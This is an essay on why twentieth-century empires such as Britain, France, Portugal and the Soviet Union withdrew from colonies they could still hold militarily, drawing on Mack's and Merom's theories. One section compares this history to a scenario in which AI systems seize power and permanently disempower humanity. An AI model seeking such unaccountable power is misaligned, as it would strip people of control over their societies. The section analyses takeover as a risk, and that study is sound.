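# Why twentieth-century empires lost the will to rule, and whether AI rulers could

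## What does it mean for an empire to lose the will to rule?

Decolonization is the transfer of rule from an imperial home country to the people of a territory it governed. Most of it happened in the thirty years after the Second World War. *Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) reports that about 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and other dependencies in 1938, not counting self-governing British dominions such as Canada. The United Nations now lists seventeen such territories, with about 2 million inhabitants.

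One common explanation for the speed of the change is that the ruling countries lost the will to rule. Their armies were mostly undefeated and far better equipped than the people who opposed them, but the countries left anyway. Losing the will to rule means that the people who governed the empire, paid for it or fought for it became unwilling to continue while they still could.

### The terms

A metropole is the home country that rules an empire, including its government and the taxpayers, voters and soldiers the government depends on. A colony is a subordinate territory that the metropole rules, usually from a distance and without giving most of the inhabitants an equal say. Settlers are people from the metropole, or their descendants, who live permanently in a colony.

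French Algeria had all of these, with France as the metropole. French law treated Algeria as part of France, but the Muslim majority, eight or nine million people in the 1950s, had far less political influence than the million or so European settlers. The war for independence began in 1954, and both the war and French rule ended in 1962.

Most of the argument depends on two further terms, capability and resolve. Capability is having the troops, weapons and money to hold a territory. Resolve is a ruler's willingness to keep accepting the losses and expense of holding it. In 1954 French governments had both the capability and the resolve to hold Algeria. In 1962 they still had an army there that the insurgents could not drive out, but too few people in France were prepared to keep it there.

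Capability and resolve are hard to separate in practice, because a government can usually get more troops and money if it is willing to tax and conscript more heavily. A rough test is whether the rulers could have kept the territory by using more of the resources they had. Japan in 1945 could not have, because American forces destroyed its empire and left Tokyo no decision to make about retreat. The Soviet Union in 1989 probably could have, since its army had put down risings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, had marched into Czechoslovakia in 1968, and was still stationed across Eastern Europe when the communist governments there fell. Most cases lie somewhere between, and judging them depends on how much sacrifice one thinks a government could reasonably have demanded.

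Counting the Soviet Union among the decolonizing powers is contentious. Klose's *Decolonization and Revolution* treats the Soviet collapse of 1985–1991 as a fourth phase of decolonization, after the revolutions in the Americas, the slow independence of the British dominions and the end of the overseas empires. Jansen and Osterhammel caution against taking the comparison too far, because the Soviet republics had no worldwide movement behind them, racism played hardly any part, and local people already held far more of the senior posts than they ever did in an overseas colony. The word is now used even more broadly, and Cooper's *Decolonizing Decolonization* (2025) notes calls to decolonize everything from the university to Russia. The dispute matters less for the question of resolve, because the leaders in Moscow, like those in Paris and London, had an army available and for the most part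 stopped using it.

### The withdrawals

Of the main withdrawals between 1947 and 1991, only one followed a defeat in the field that settled the war.

| Territory | Year | Ruler | Had the ruler's army been beaten there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1947 | Britain | No |
| Burma and Ceylon | 1948 | Britain | No |
| Palestine | 1948 | Britain | No |
| Indonesia | 1949 | Netherlands | No, but the United States threatened to cut off aid |
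| Indochina | 1954 | France | Yes, at Dien Bien Phu |
| Ghana | 1957 | Britain | No; there was no war |
| Most of French West and Equatorial Africa | 1960 | France | No; there was no war |
| Belgian Congo | 1960 | Belgium | No; there was no war |
| Algeria | 1962 | France | No |
| Kenya | 1963 | Britain | No; it had put down the rising |
| Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique, Angola | 1974–75 | Portugal | No, though it was hard pressed in Guinea-Bissau |
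| Afghanistan | 1989 | Soviet Union | No |
| Eastern Europe | 1989 | Soviet Union | No; there was no war |
| The non-Russian Soviet republics | 1991 | Soviet Union | No |

Afghanistan differs from the other cases because the Soviet army was propping up a friendly government there and Moscow never formally ruled the country. Even the one "yes" needs qualifying, because the garrison that surrendered at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954 was a small part of France's forces in Indochina, and a new government in Paris made peace that July.

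However, an empire may be unable to hold a territory even if its army is unbeaten. In Klose's account, the British had to acknowledge in 1947 that their position in India was a lost cause, although nobody had defeated them in battle there. A government whose army wins every battle can still be unable to collect taxes, staff the courts or find local people willing to work for it.

A list of withdrawals also leaves out the times the same rulers used force and stayed. French troops crushed a major uprising in Madagascar in 1947–49, with great brutality and, from Paris's point of view, with success. Madagascar became independent in 1960 anyway. The same imperial government could be ready to kill for a colony and then hand it over about a decade later, and that change needs explaining. Jansen and Osterhammel similarly think it naive to ask why overseas empires ended at all. They would rather ask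 why the process began when it did, why it turned violent in some places and not others, and why the rulers so often lost control of it.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that these rulers left because holding on had become too expensive or too unpopular at home. The unburdening model is the nearest of the five explanations of decolonization that Jansen and Osterhammel distinguish. In this model, politicians and officials in the metropole deliberately gave up positions that had become expensive, politically risky, of doubtful military value, bad for the country's reputation and less and less popular with the public.

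The other four explanations are that the rulers were carrying out a long-standing plan to prepare colonies for self-government, that national movements threw the rulers out, that business interests found they could keep profiting without the expense of direct rule, and that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union left no room for the old colonial powers. Historians mostly combine these explanations, and Klose sees the end of colonial rule as the joint result of developments in the colonizing countries, in the colonies and in international politics.

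Strikes, boycotts, guerrilla attacks and votes at the United Nations made it harder for empires to stay. Algerians, for example, kept up the war that French voters grew tired of. Resistance and loss of will are therefore not strictly competing explanations, since the first can produce the second. The political scientist Andrew Mack developed a theory of how this happens in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). The claim under test is that resistance worked mainly through opinion and politics in the ruling country, and would have achieved much less against rulers with no home public to worry about.

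"Too costly or too unpopular at home" runs together four things that can come apart.

Fiscal strain is the plainest reason for an empire to lose the will to rule. Garrisons and colonial administrations cost money, and after 1945 so did the schools, roads and development schemes that the rulers had begun to promise. Klose partly attributes British and French acceptance of reform in West Africa to the growing burden on their budgets, and he traces Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union to an economic crisis that military spending had helped to cause. But in 1945 economic need had been a reason to keep colonies. British and French leaders wanted the colonies' minerals to rebuild their own economies, and set about exploiting Africa more intensively. Portugal doesn't fit the explanation well either, since it was among the poorest countries in Western Europe and held on longest of all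 the overseas empires.

Domestic politics covers the ways discontent reaches the people who decide. In Britain and France, it could do so through elections, parliaments and the press. Portugal was a dictatorship, so unhappy voters could not remove the government, which fought in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique from the early 1960s until army officers overthrew it in April 1974. Klose traces that revolution to the colonial wars. If he is right, there was a limit to what Portugal could ask of its people even without free elections, but that limit took longer to reach, and reaching it brought down the regime. Domestic politics could also work against withdrawal. Settlers in Kenya and Algeria insisted on keeping minority rule and demanded troops from the metropole to defend it, and those in Algeria had representatives and allies in Paris.

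Conscript casualties are deaths and injuries among young men whom the state has compelled to serve. France sent conscripts to Algeria, Portugal sent them to Africa and the Soviet Union sent them to Afghanistan. The argument is that deaths among professional soldiers or troops recruited in the colonies cause little stir in the metropole, while conscripts come from ordinary families all over the country. This cannot explain the end of empire in Ghana or the Belgian Congo, where there was no such war. It can explain more about the three long wars, but even there one has to show that the deaths influenced the people who decided to withdraw, not just that there were many.

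Elite opinion is what ministers, officials, officers, party leaders and prominent writers thought of empire, both whether it was right and whether it was useful. It changed greatly and quickly. Just after the Second World War, British and French leaders thought their empires made them the equals of the United States and the Soviet Union. In February 1960 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the South African parliament that a "wind of change" was blowing through the continent. That December the UN General Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination. Jansen and Osterhammel think one of the most important causes of the end of colonialism was that growing numbers of people, in the metropoles as well as the colonies, could no longer see the point of it. They add that in earlier ages everybody had expected a new empire to replace a fallen one, whereas in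 the twentieth century foreign rule itself fell into disrepute.

Elite opinion is the hardest of the four to test. Politicians who decide to leave a colony to save money often then adopt a principle that requires leaving, and cite that principle in their speeches and memoirs. The useful evidence comes from leaders who changed their minds about empire before the costs rose, or who left while still believing in it.

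### Why the question arises for AI

The end of the empires bears on a dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will permanently disempower humanity. AI disempowerment means that people have lost the power to decide how their societies are run because AI systems hold or exercise it. AI controllers are systems that hold power over people and do not answer to them. They might seize that power, as Bales (2024) considers in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, or people might hand it over gradually until the economy and the state no longer needed people, as *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over the course of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it. Long duration alone does not meet that definition. Portuguese rule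 in Africa, for example, lasted for centuries and then ended within two years. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bales is more doubtful. He assumes that AI systems gain substantial power, but still finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require an extreme degree of power, and he thinks the case for that is speculative.

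AI rule might end as European rule did, since conquered peoples have regained their independence, often from much stronger rulers. This comparison would be harder to sustain for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in practically every field. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes AI of that kind and points out that it would have no use for people, whereas conquerors did have a use for those they conquered. But the loss of control could be permanent even without superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people can lose adequate control of systems that do not surpass them in every domain, if those systems are numerous enough or sit close enough to important decisions. Such systems might make mistakes and suffer setbacks, as colonial governments did, but the loss would still be permanent if no setback let people regain control. Whether a setback would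 do so depends on why the earlier rulers left. If they left because taxpayers, voters, conscripts and ministers at home had had enough, the precedent applies to AI only so far as AI controllers would be likely to depend on people in that position.

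## How can a stronger power lose without being beaten in battle?

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 soldiers there, yet it withdrew. Andrew Mack begins *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* with this comparison. He adds Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden and the American war in Vietnam as cases in which local nationalists achieved their aims against an industrial power with overwhelming military superiority.

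These were asymmetric conflicts, by which Mack means wars that threaten only one side's survival. The stronger side can lose such a war through political attrition. Its army stays intact, but its government gradually loses the political ability to keep the army fighting.

### How political attrition works

The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought the French in Indochina, had no means of invading France. Even if they had destroyed every French unit in the colony, France would still have had the means to raise and send more troops. Mack puts the garrison lost at Dien Bien Phu at 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina, and adds that the United States was paying for most of the war. But the defeat destroyed the French government's political ability to send more men. Since insurgents in this position cannot disarm the colonial power, Mack concludes that they can win only by making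 its government unable or unwilling to continue.

To make a stronger power lose without beating it in battle, the weaker side must first avoid defeat itself. Many colonial armies of the nineteenth century won quickly because their opponents met them in the open, as the Sudanese met the British at Omdurman in 1898. Later insurgents hid among the population, in cities or in forests. Mack's theory covers only half of the problem, because he takes their survival as given and says little about how they managed it.

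The weaker side also has far more at stake. People under occupation may lose everything, so groups that normally quarrel join a common front. For the stronger power, the war is one policy among many. Mack contrasts the United States in Vietnam with Britain in the Second World War, when the parties formed a coalition government and suspended elections. Nobody in Britain in 1940 could seriously propose spending less on the war and more on housing. In a limited war such proposals are bound to come up, and ministers who want to fight have to compete with colleagues who want the money, men and political effort for something else.

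As a result, governments use only a fraction of their strength. At the peak of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam made up about a quarter of one percent of the American population. Early on, a government sees no need for more troops because it expects to win easily. Later it may see the need but be unable to get them. In early 1968 the Vietnamese communists launched the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, and suffered very heavy losses. The American generals asked for another 200,000 men, and the government refused such a request for the first time, even though the military situation had worsened.

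Mack thinks the direct costs of a war, deaths and spending, matter strategically only when they turn into psychological and political costs, which he calls indirect. A longer war may require higher taxes and conscription, and it will probably bring inflation. People accept these things when they believe the country is in danger. Otherwise, those who lose by the war start asking what it is for, and so do soldiers. Mack cites the mutinies, desertions, drug addiction and murders of officers in the American army during its last years in Vietnam, and reports that some senior officers wanted to withdraw before morale collapsed completely.

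Moral objections also depend on the stakes. The British public showed little outrage at the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, while napalm and the bombing of villages in Vietnam caused widespread protest. Mack thinks this is because people are slower to question a war's methods when they believe their own survival depends on the war, not because the British cared less about suffering.

Finally, the quarrel over the war takes up the government's time, splits parties and crowds out whatever else ministers hoped to achieve. A minister who still believes that the war is just and winnable may want it over because it is wrecking the rest of the government's programme.

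Sending more troops does not solve the government's problem. If the army spreads out to control territory, it is weak everywhere, but if it concentrates, it leaves most of the country to the insurgents. A much larger force can do both, but it adds to the strain at home, while bringing soldiers home to calm the public weakens the army in the field. Mack takes this point from Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap, who had planned their wars around it. Insurgents who understand it will try to provoke escalation.

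### What Mack does not claim

Mack thinks the process is mainly a shift in the balance between the metropole's factions for and against the war, rather than a steady rise in war-weariness across the whole population. Some groups, such as arms manufacturers and people with strong ideological commitments, may support the war to the end.

In his account, leaders concede because they have no choice, not because they change their minds. He gives even less weight to the idea that argument gradually persuades them their policy is wrong than he gives to general weariness. This puts him at odds with historians who emphasize changing elite opinion about empire. He may be right about governments in the middle of a war. His theory could apply only indirectly to colonies that became independent without one, if leaders left early because they had seen what such wars did to other governments.

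Mack also admits that he cannot generalize about pressure from abroad. The American threat to cut off Marshall Plan aid was decisive for the Dutch in Indonesia, while Britain felt hardly any outside pressure over its war against the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya. An observer could not have predicted this difference from the structure of the two conflicts.

More seriously, Mack sometimes writes as if the outcome were inevitable. In his conclusion, written in 1974, he says of both Portugal in Africa and Britain in Northern Ireland that the question was "no longer whether to withdraw but rather when and how". He was right about Portugal, but Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. One could reply that the costs there never rose high enough, but Mack doesn't explain how to tell in advance what level would be enough. A defender of his theory can therefore count any withdrawal as confirmation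 and say that any country that hasn't withdrawn needs more time.

### A small model of the decision

A simple rule makes it easier to see which quantities matter. Neither Mack nor anyone else discussed in this section proposed it, and the numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a ruler facing a revolt decides each year whether to stay for another year, and stays while

pV + b + L ≥ f + wd

The left side gives the reasons for staying. Here p is the chance of ending the revolt in the coming year, and V is what ending it would be worth to the ruler. The yearly benefit of ruling the territory is b, and L is the yearly value of whatever leaving would forfeit, such as a military position or the loyalty of other territories. The right side gives the reasons against staying. The year's cost in money is f, the number of the ruler's own people who die is d, and w is the political damage from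 each death. All the values are in the same arbitrary units, and d can count deaths in thousands if w is the damage per thousand.

Let p = 0.1, V = 100, b = 2, L = 0, f = 6 and d = 3. The left side is then 10 + 2 + 0 = 12. If w = 1, the right side is 6 + 3 = 9, and the ruler stays. The two sides are equal at w = 2. If w rises to 3, the right side is 6 + 9 = 15, and the ruler leaves, even though the army is as strong as before, is losing no more men, and has the same chance of winning.

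| Change from the starting case | Reasons to stay | Costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 1) | 12 | 9 | Stay |
| Each death costs more politically (w = 3) | 12 | 15 | Leave |
| w = 3, but leaving would forfeit something important (L = 5) | 17 | 15 | Stay |
| w = 3, but the army will almost certainly win this year (p = 0.9) | 92 | 15 | Stay |

Insurgents can affect either side of the rule. At w = 1 they could also force a withdrawal by reducing p to below 0.07, and to do that they need only convince the ruler that the war will go on and on. If the ruler escalates by doubling the force, so that f = 12 and d = 6, the costs at w = 1 rise to 18, and another year of the larger war is worth fighting only if p rises to at least 0.16.

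The rule looks only one year ahead, but a government may fight on through a bad year if it expects much better odds the next. Governments in these wars often expected that. The rule also treats the ruler as one person with a single set of priorities, whereas Mack describes a struggle between factions. In practice that struggle determines w, which depends on who is dying, who hears about it, whether the people who object can make trouble for the government, and how much trouble the struggle has already caused.

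### Are dictatorships exposed too?

An obvious objection to Mack's theory in 1974 was that the powers that had given in were mostly democracies. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had crushed opposition in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the Portuguese dictatorship was still fighting in Africa. Some supporters of the American war concluded that open debate was the weakness, and Mack thinks they came close to recommending censorship.

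He concedes that a closed regime can ban opposition, hide its casualties and keep the cost of the war out of the newspapers. Even the United States limited scrutiny in Laos, where its bombing created more civilian refugees than in Vietnam but drew far less protest, because the authorities kept reporters out of the battle zones. But he argues that the problem remains, because every political system has to divide up limited resources and a long war takes a large share of them. In a closed system, the dispute over those resources takes place mostly inside the ruling elite.

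Mack's example is Portugal. Ordinary Portuguese could not campaign against the African wars, though thousands showed their discontent with life at home by emigrating to richer European countries. The elite openly disagreed about the country's future. Some still believed in a Portuguese Africa, some looked to Brazil, and a younger group of technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community, which they knew were impossible while the wars continued. Mack wrote this before the coup of April 1974 and added a note about it at the end. Portugal is better evidence than most of his cases because he identified the division before he knew the outcome. But he did not predict a coup, and a disagreement among technocrats about trade is quite different from a mutiny.

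Mack says the Soviet side broke local resistance in Hungary and Czechoslovakia too quickly and effectively for attrition to begin. In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed a rising in Hungary that had brought in a government determined to leave the Soviet alliance. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end a programme of political reform. Neither intervention produced a long casualty list or unexplained expense for anyone in Moscow to complain about.

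He also thinks the Soviet leaders had more at stake than a colonial power usually did. Czechoslovakia processed raw materials from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and formed a corridor from Western Europe to the Soviet border. Armies from the west had invaded Russia twice that century and killed millions of people. Above all, a communist government that acted independently might set an example to the other satellites, and eventually to the Soviet republics.

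In both countries, p was close to 1 and L was large. Either would have been enough to keep the ruler in place, so we cannot tell from these two cases which one did. Nor can we rule out the regime's closed character as the explanation. A comparison with quick wars fought by democracies helps a little. Crooked Timber's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2004) cites the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 as a war too small to cause trouble at home. A government can fight such a war with the spare capacity of its professional forces and without a special vote of funds, and the war is usually over before an opposition has time to form. So a fast victory protects democratic governments as well. But Grenada was tiny, and we can learn little from it about how Americans would have reacted to a quick and bloody operation on the scale of Budapest.

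### Merom: too many casualties or too much brutality

The political scientist Gil Merom thinks the type of government matters much more than Mack allows. He argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that democracies fail because they find it extremely difficult to raise violence and brutality to the level that victory requires. He studies France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon at length, and the United States in Vietnam more briefly.

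To win a ground war against guerrillas, a state needs its people to accept some combination of their own soldiers' deaths and the harm those soldiers do to others. The less they accept of one, the more they must accept of the other. An army that searches villages on foot loses more soldiers than one that shells them from a distance, but it kills fewer civilians. Merom imagines two extreme societies, neither of which can win a ground war. One will sacrifice itself endlessly but won't hurt anybody, and the other will do anything to its enemies but can't bear to lose a soldier.

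Citizens in real democracies object both to their own soldiers' deaths and to the war on moral grounds, which traps the government. If it uses more firepower to limit its own casualties, it strengthens the moral opposition. If it holds back to satisfy the moral critics, more soldiers die and their families turn against the war. Arreguín-Toft (2005), in a review of *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, describes the book's claim as a constraint on casualties both suffered and inflicted.

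Merom names three conditions under which a state falls into this trap. First, the state must depend heavily on society for the war, above all for soldiers, which he calls instrumental dependence. Second, the state and its liberal citizens must disagree widely about how much sacrifice it may demand and how much brutality it may permit, which he calls the normative difference. Third, the citizens who object must have political influence. They are usually a minority, led by educated members of the middle class who can speak out through the press, the universities and street protest. The government then tends to make things worse by lying about the war or suppressing dissent, and people who had tolerated the war start to see it as a threat to democracy at home.

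In his view neither objection is strong enough alone. Moral critics speak early but remain few, and a government can quiet the more numerous self-interested critics by protecting its soldiers with more brutal methods. He finds both patterns in Vietnam. For years student deferments shielded the sons of the educated middle class from the draft, and President Lyndon Johnson left most of the reservists at home. In 1969, under Richard Nixon, a draft lottery exposed many more students, and campus protests became angrier even as American casualties fell sharply from their 1968 level. The protests weakened once Nixon had withdrawn enough troops to remove the danger, and he was able to keep bombing, and even increase it, until American involvement ended.

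This is good evidence that w can rise while d falls, because w depends partly on whose sons are at risk. It is weaker evidence that the public would not tolerate brutality, because by Merom's own account the protest faded even though the bombing went on after the ground troops had left. The Vietnam case may show that fear of the draft drove most of the protest, and that moral outrage mainly gave protesters a way to express it.

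Lebanon shows the same gap between deaths and their political effect. By Merom's calculation, annual deaths per thousand troops at peak deployment were about 13 for the United States in Vietnam, 6.5 for France in Algeria and about 2 for Israel in Lebanon. Israel, which invaded in 1982, nevertheless went on the defensive soonest and had pulled most of the way back within three years, although it kept troops in a strip of southern Lebanon until 2000. Its army was full of conscripts and reservists from every part of society, including the educated class. In 1982 the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, hesitated to call up a reserve paratroop brigade because he feared its influence on other units. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since Israel sent about 2 percent of its Jewish and Druze population to Lebanon, while France sent a little over 1 percent of its population to Algeria,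 and a lower death rate among a larger share of the population can affect nearly as many families.

To capture Merom's trade-off, the model needs one more term, for public outrage at harsh methods. Suppose that in the w = 3 case the ruler turns to harsher methods, which cut deaths from 3 to 1 and raise the chance of ending the revolt from 0.1 to 0.2. The reasons to stay are now 22 and the costs are 9, so a ruler whose public does not care what happens to the rebels will stay. A government whose public is outraged will leave if the outrage adds more than 13 to its costs.

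### Where Mack and Merom part

Mack and Merom agree that these wars are lost at home, but they differ about the cause. Mack argues that this kind of war will divide any metropole if it lasts long enough. Merom attributes the losses to the kind of state fighting the war. He writes that states other than democracies "are not prone to lose small wars", and that when they do lose, it is mostly for ordinary reasons of military strength.

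Merom's best argument is that rebels in earlier centuries usually lost, even though they often faced extermination and so had more at stake than later rebels. This counts against scholars who say the weaker side wins because it has more at stake. According to Arreguín-Toft (2001), the political scientist Robert Pape puts Mack in a closely related group, which explains outcomes by the balance of interests. In 1904 the German army in South-West Africa, now Namibia, drove the Herero into a desert and closed off the ways out for about a year. Merom estimates that German campaigns of this kind killed between 50 and 80 percent of the peoples who rebelled. All of Mack's structural conditions were present, since the Herero could not invade Germany and the war was total for them but limited for Germany. On Merom's view, Germany lacked a public that could stop the campaign.

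Mack's partial answer is that earlier colonial wars were mostly too short to divide opinion at home. He notes two exceptions, the Boer War of 1899–1902 and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22, in which long and bitter resistance did produce opposition in Britain. Both fit his theory well, but they also fit Merom's, because Britain by then had a wide franchise and a free press. The earlier wars were short partly because of how they were fought, since a general who is free to starve a whole people can finish a war before anyone at home has time to object.

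Merom adds that Tibetans and Kurds have suffered at least as much as Algerians did, and fought as bravely, without winning independence from China or Iraq. Mack's framework can explain these cases only by stressing how much Beijing and Baghdad had at stake in land they regarded as part of the state. Mack makes a similar exception for settler regimes, which fight for their own survival because they have no metropole to retreat to. These exceptions are reasonable, but each makes the explanation depend less on the structure of the war and more on the particular ruler.

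Quiggin (2004), in *Merom review*, takes a position between these two. He thinks that every kind of state has had trouble because it depends on society for the means of war, and that the resulting domestic conflicts have often brought down regimes. Democracies have more difficulty because they must allow open debate, and conscription is hard to enforce when even a fairly small minority strongly opposes the war. On this view, a dictatorship can delay such a conflict for longer, but its rulers are more likely to lose power when it comes.

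Portugal and the Soviet Union are therefore the most useful cases for choosing between these accounts. If Merom is right, a dictatorship that gives up a small war should have been short of men, money or arms. If Mack is right, it could have had enough of all three and still given up because its leaders disagreed about whether the war was worth fighting.

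## Why did Britain give up its empire in two waves, 1947–48 and 1957–68?

Britain gave up most of its empire in two waves. British rule ended in India, Pakistan, Burma, Ceylon and Palestine between August 1947 and May 1948. Over the next eight years the only large territory to become independent was Sudan, which Britain had ruled jointly with Egypt. Then, between 1957 and 1968, Britain left Malaya, Cyprus, Aden, nearly all of its African colonies and the larger Caribbean ones.

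Britain was short of money for much of this period, including the years between the waves, so lack of money alone cannot explain why the withdrawals came in two waves.

### Money and manpower after 1945

During the war the United States sent Britain food, raw materials and weapons under Lend-Lease, so Britain did not have to pay for them in dollars. The Allies had expected to fight Japan for about eighteen months after Germany surrendered. The atomic bombs cut this to three months, and the United States stopped Lend-Lease almost at once. By then British exports were at 40 percent of their 1938 level, according to *British Overseas Military Commitments 1945-47*. British negotiators hoped for a grant from Washington but got a loan of $3.75 billion. In return they had to promise that from July 1947 foreigners could change the pounds they earned into dollars.

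Britain also came out of the war in debt to its own empire. It had bought Indian supplies and paid for Indian troops abroad on credit, and by 1945 it owed India about £1.3 billion in what officials called sterling balances. Before the war India had owed Britain money, and Britain had kept control of Indian finances partly to protect its lenders, a reason that no longer applied.

Soldiers were scarce as well. In mid-1945 more than nine million people in Britain were serving in the armed forces or making supplies for them, and exports could not recover until most of them returned to civilian work. By the end of 1946 about 1.4 million were still in uniform. Britain was policing more territory than ever because it was occupying parts of Germany, Austria and Italy and supporting the Greek government while trying to keep order in India and Palestine.

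In February 1946 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Hugh Dalton, told the Cabinet that it must cut military spending overseas or cut food rations and imports of raw materials. He also circulated a paper by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned ministers that they were "going down the drain at a great pace". Keynes wanted to limit the forces outside Europe to 250,000, about half the number planned for the end of the year.

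The Cabinet cut the defence budget by less than a tenth and kept its commitments. Britain's balance-of-payments deficit that year was £384 million, about half what the negotiators in Washington had forecast, which made the problem somewhat less urgent. But military spending abroad came to £374 million, nearly as much as the whole deficit. For about eighteen months after the war, ministers held on to Britain's position overseas despite warnings that they could not afford it.

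### Three decisions in a week

In the first weeks of 1947 coal ran short, and blizzards kept much of the supply from reaching factories and power stations. The government restricted electricity, and unemployment rose for a time to more than two million.

On 14 February 1947 the Cabinet decided to hand the problem of Palestine to the United Nations. On 18 February the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the House of Commons of the decision, and the Cabinet fixed a date for leaving India. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that date on 20 February. The next day Britain told the United States that it would end its support for Greece on 31 March.

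*British Overseas Military Commitments 1945-47* argues that economic weakness made it urgent for Britain to reduce some of its commitments, but that political and military considerations mostly decided which ones it gave up and when. It disputes the view, held by many people at the time, that Britain gave them up because it had run out of money.

Money mattered most in the case of Greece. Dalton had argued for months against spending more there, and he told Attlee that the Greeks were "a very poor investment for the British taxpayer". But Bevin, the most powerful minister after Attlee, had resisted him until mid-February and could have offered savings elsewhere to keep some aid going. Because he didn't, the paper concludes that he used the Treasury's demand to push the United States into taking responsibility for the eastern Mediterranean. The move worked, since President Harry Truman asked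 Congress for $400 million for Greece and Turkey three weeks later. That doesn't prove Bevin planned it, and he may simply have been tired of fighting the Treasury during a fuel crisis.

The paper also separates economic from military reasons a little too neatly. Britain was short of troops partly because it was sending soldiers home to work in factories, so a minister who said there were no spare divisions was also describing an economic problem.

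### India: the instruments of rule

India had been cheap for Britain to hold. Indian taxes paid for most of the Indian army, which gave Britain a reserve of about 250,000 men for use elsewhere in Asia and the Middle East. Britain normally kept only about 70,000 of its own soldiers in India, roughly one for every 5,000 inhabitants, so its rule depended on Indian soldiers, policemen and officials following British orders.

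The war weakened this arrangement, because Britain had to promote Indians quickly to senior posts in the army and civil service. Attlee told the Commons that both now relied very largely on Indians (Hansard, 1947). In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in Bombay over their food, pay and treatment by British officers. The mutiny spread to other ports and drew in as many as 20,000 men. It collapsed within a week, but it gave British planners a reason to doubt whether Indian forces would obey orders against an independence movement.

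That June the Cabinet's Defence Committee concluded that if Britain went back on its promise of independence and the Indian forces turned against it, Britain would have to send five more divisions. One would come from the Middle East, two from Greece, one from Germany and one from the Italian border, which would end the British military presence in Greece and halve the occupation force in Germany. Ministers thought that continuing to rule would mean staying about fifteen more years. Attlee doubted that the Labour Party would accept this or that British troops would be willing to carry it out.

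Lord Wavell, the viceroy who governed India for Britain, thought the government could not keep control beyond March 1948. In autumn 1946 he proposed what became known as the breakdown plan. If the Hindu and Muslim parties could not agree on a constitution, British officials and troops would leave the southern provinces first, withdraw northwards in stages, and be out of the country by spring 1948.

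Ministers disliked the plan because it looked like a retreat, and Bevin feared that appearing to abandon India would weaken Britain's position in the world. But they accepted Wavell's view that time was short and adopted a deadline, hoping it would force the Indian parties to agree. Attlee promised to transfer power by June 1948, and *Draft statement from Lord Pethick-Lawrence on British policy in India* (1947) made clear that Britain would leave even without an agreement. Time's *India in Four Generations* reported that Attlee "bluntly dismissed" Wavell at the same time. Wavell's successor, Lord Mountbatten, brought the date forward to 15 August 1947.

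In his last letter to the king as viceroy, Wavell wrote that British power in India had always depended on prestige rather than numbers. If he was right, five divisions could have put down a rising but could not have restored the willingness to obey that had made the country governable. By using more of its resources, Britain could probably have stayed for a few more years, but not much longer. It left because Indians were withdrawing their cooperation, which steeply increased the resources needed to stay.

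Britain was also prepared to do little to keep order as it left India. Before independence it announced that its remaining troops would not intervene in internal disorder, and secret orders allowed them to act only to protect British lives. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million, died in the violence of partition.

The year's worst financial crisis came too late to affect these decisions. When the pound became convertible on 15 July 1947, foreign holders rushed to exchange it for dollars. The government suspended convertibility on 20 August, after spending most of the American loan. India and Pakistan became independent during those five weeks, but ministers had decided six months earlier to leave.

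In Burma the army counted only three weak British battalions as reliable. Holding the country against a rebellion would have meant slowing demobilization, which the government would not consider. Burma became independent in January 1948, and Ceylon, which had been more loyal in the war, followed a month later.

### Palestine: deaths and opinion

Britain governed Palestine under a League of Nations mandate that required it to help create a Jewish national home without harming the Arab population. In its statement of 18 February 1947, reproduced in the Center for Online Judaic Studies' *February 18, 1947 Creation of Sovereign Jewish State*, the government counted about 1.2 million Arabs and 600,000 Jews there. Britain had 84,000 troops in Palestine, about one for every 21 inhabitants, and they had cost £82 million over two years.

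They still could not keep order. Jewish underground groups attacked soldiers, police and railways, and in July 1946 one of them, the Irgun, blew up the wing of the King David Hotel that housed the British administration, killing 91 people. Several hundred British soldiers, policemen and officials died in Palestine between 1945 and 1948, though the count depends on who is included.

However, money does not seem to have driven the decision to go to the United Nations. Bevin was willing to wait for the General Assembly's regular session in September and had no plans to withdraw many troops before then. In January the head of the army had offered to reinforce Palestine from Germany if necessary. Britain wanted to keep a military position there because its bases in Egypt were insecure. Bevin gave up because neither community would accept a compromise and Britain thought it had no authority to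 impose one.

Public opinion became a factor later. In July 1947 the Irgun kidnapped two British sergeants, Clifford Martin and Mervyn Paice, to stop the British from executing three of its members. The British hanged the three men on 29 July. The Irgun then hanged the sergeants and booby-trapped the ground beneath their bodies. The *Daily Express* printed a photograph of the scene on its front page, and over the following days crowds attacked Jewish shops and synagogues in Liverpool, Manchester, Glasgow and other cities. In Tel Aviv British police and soldiers killed five Jews in reprisal.

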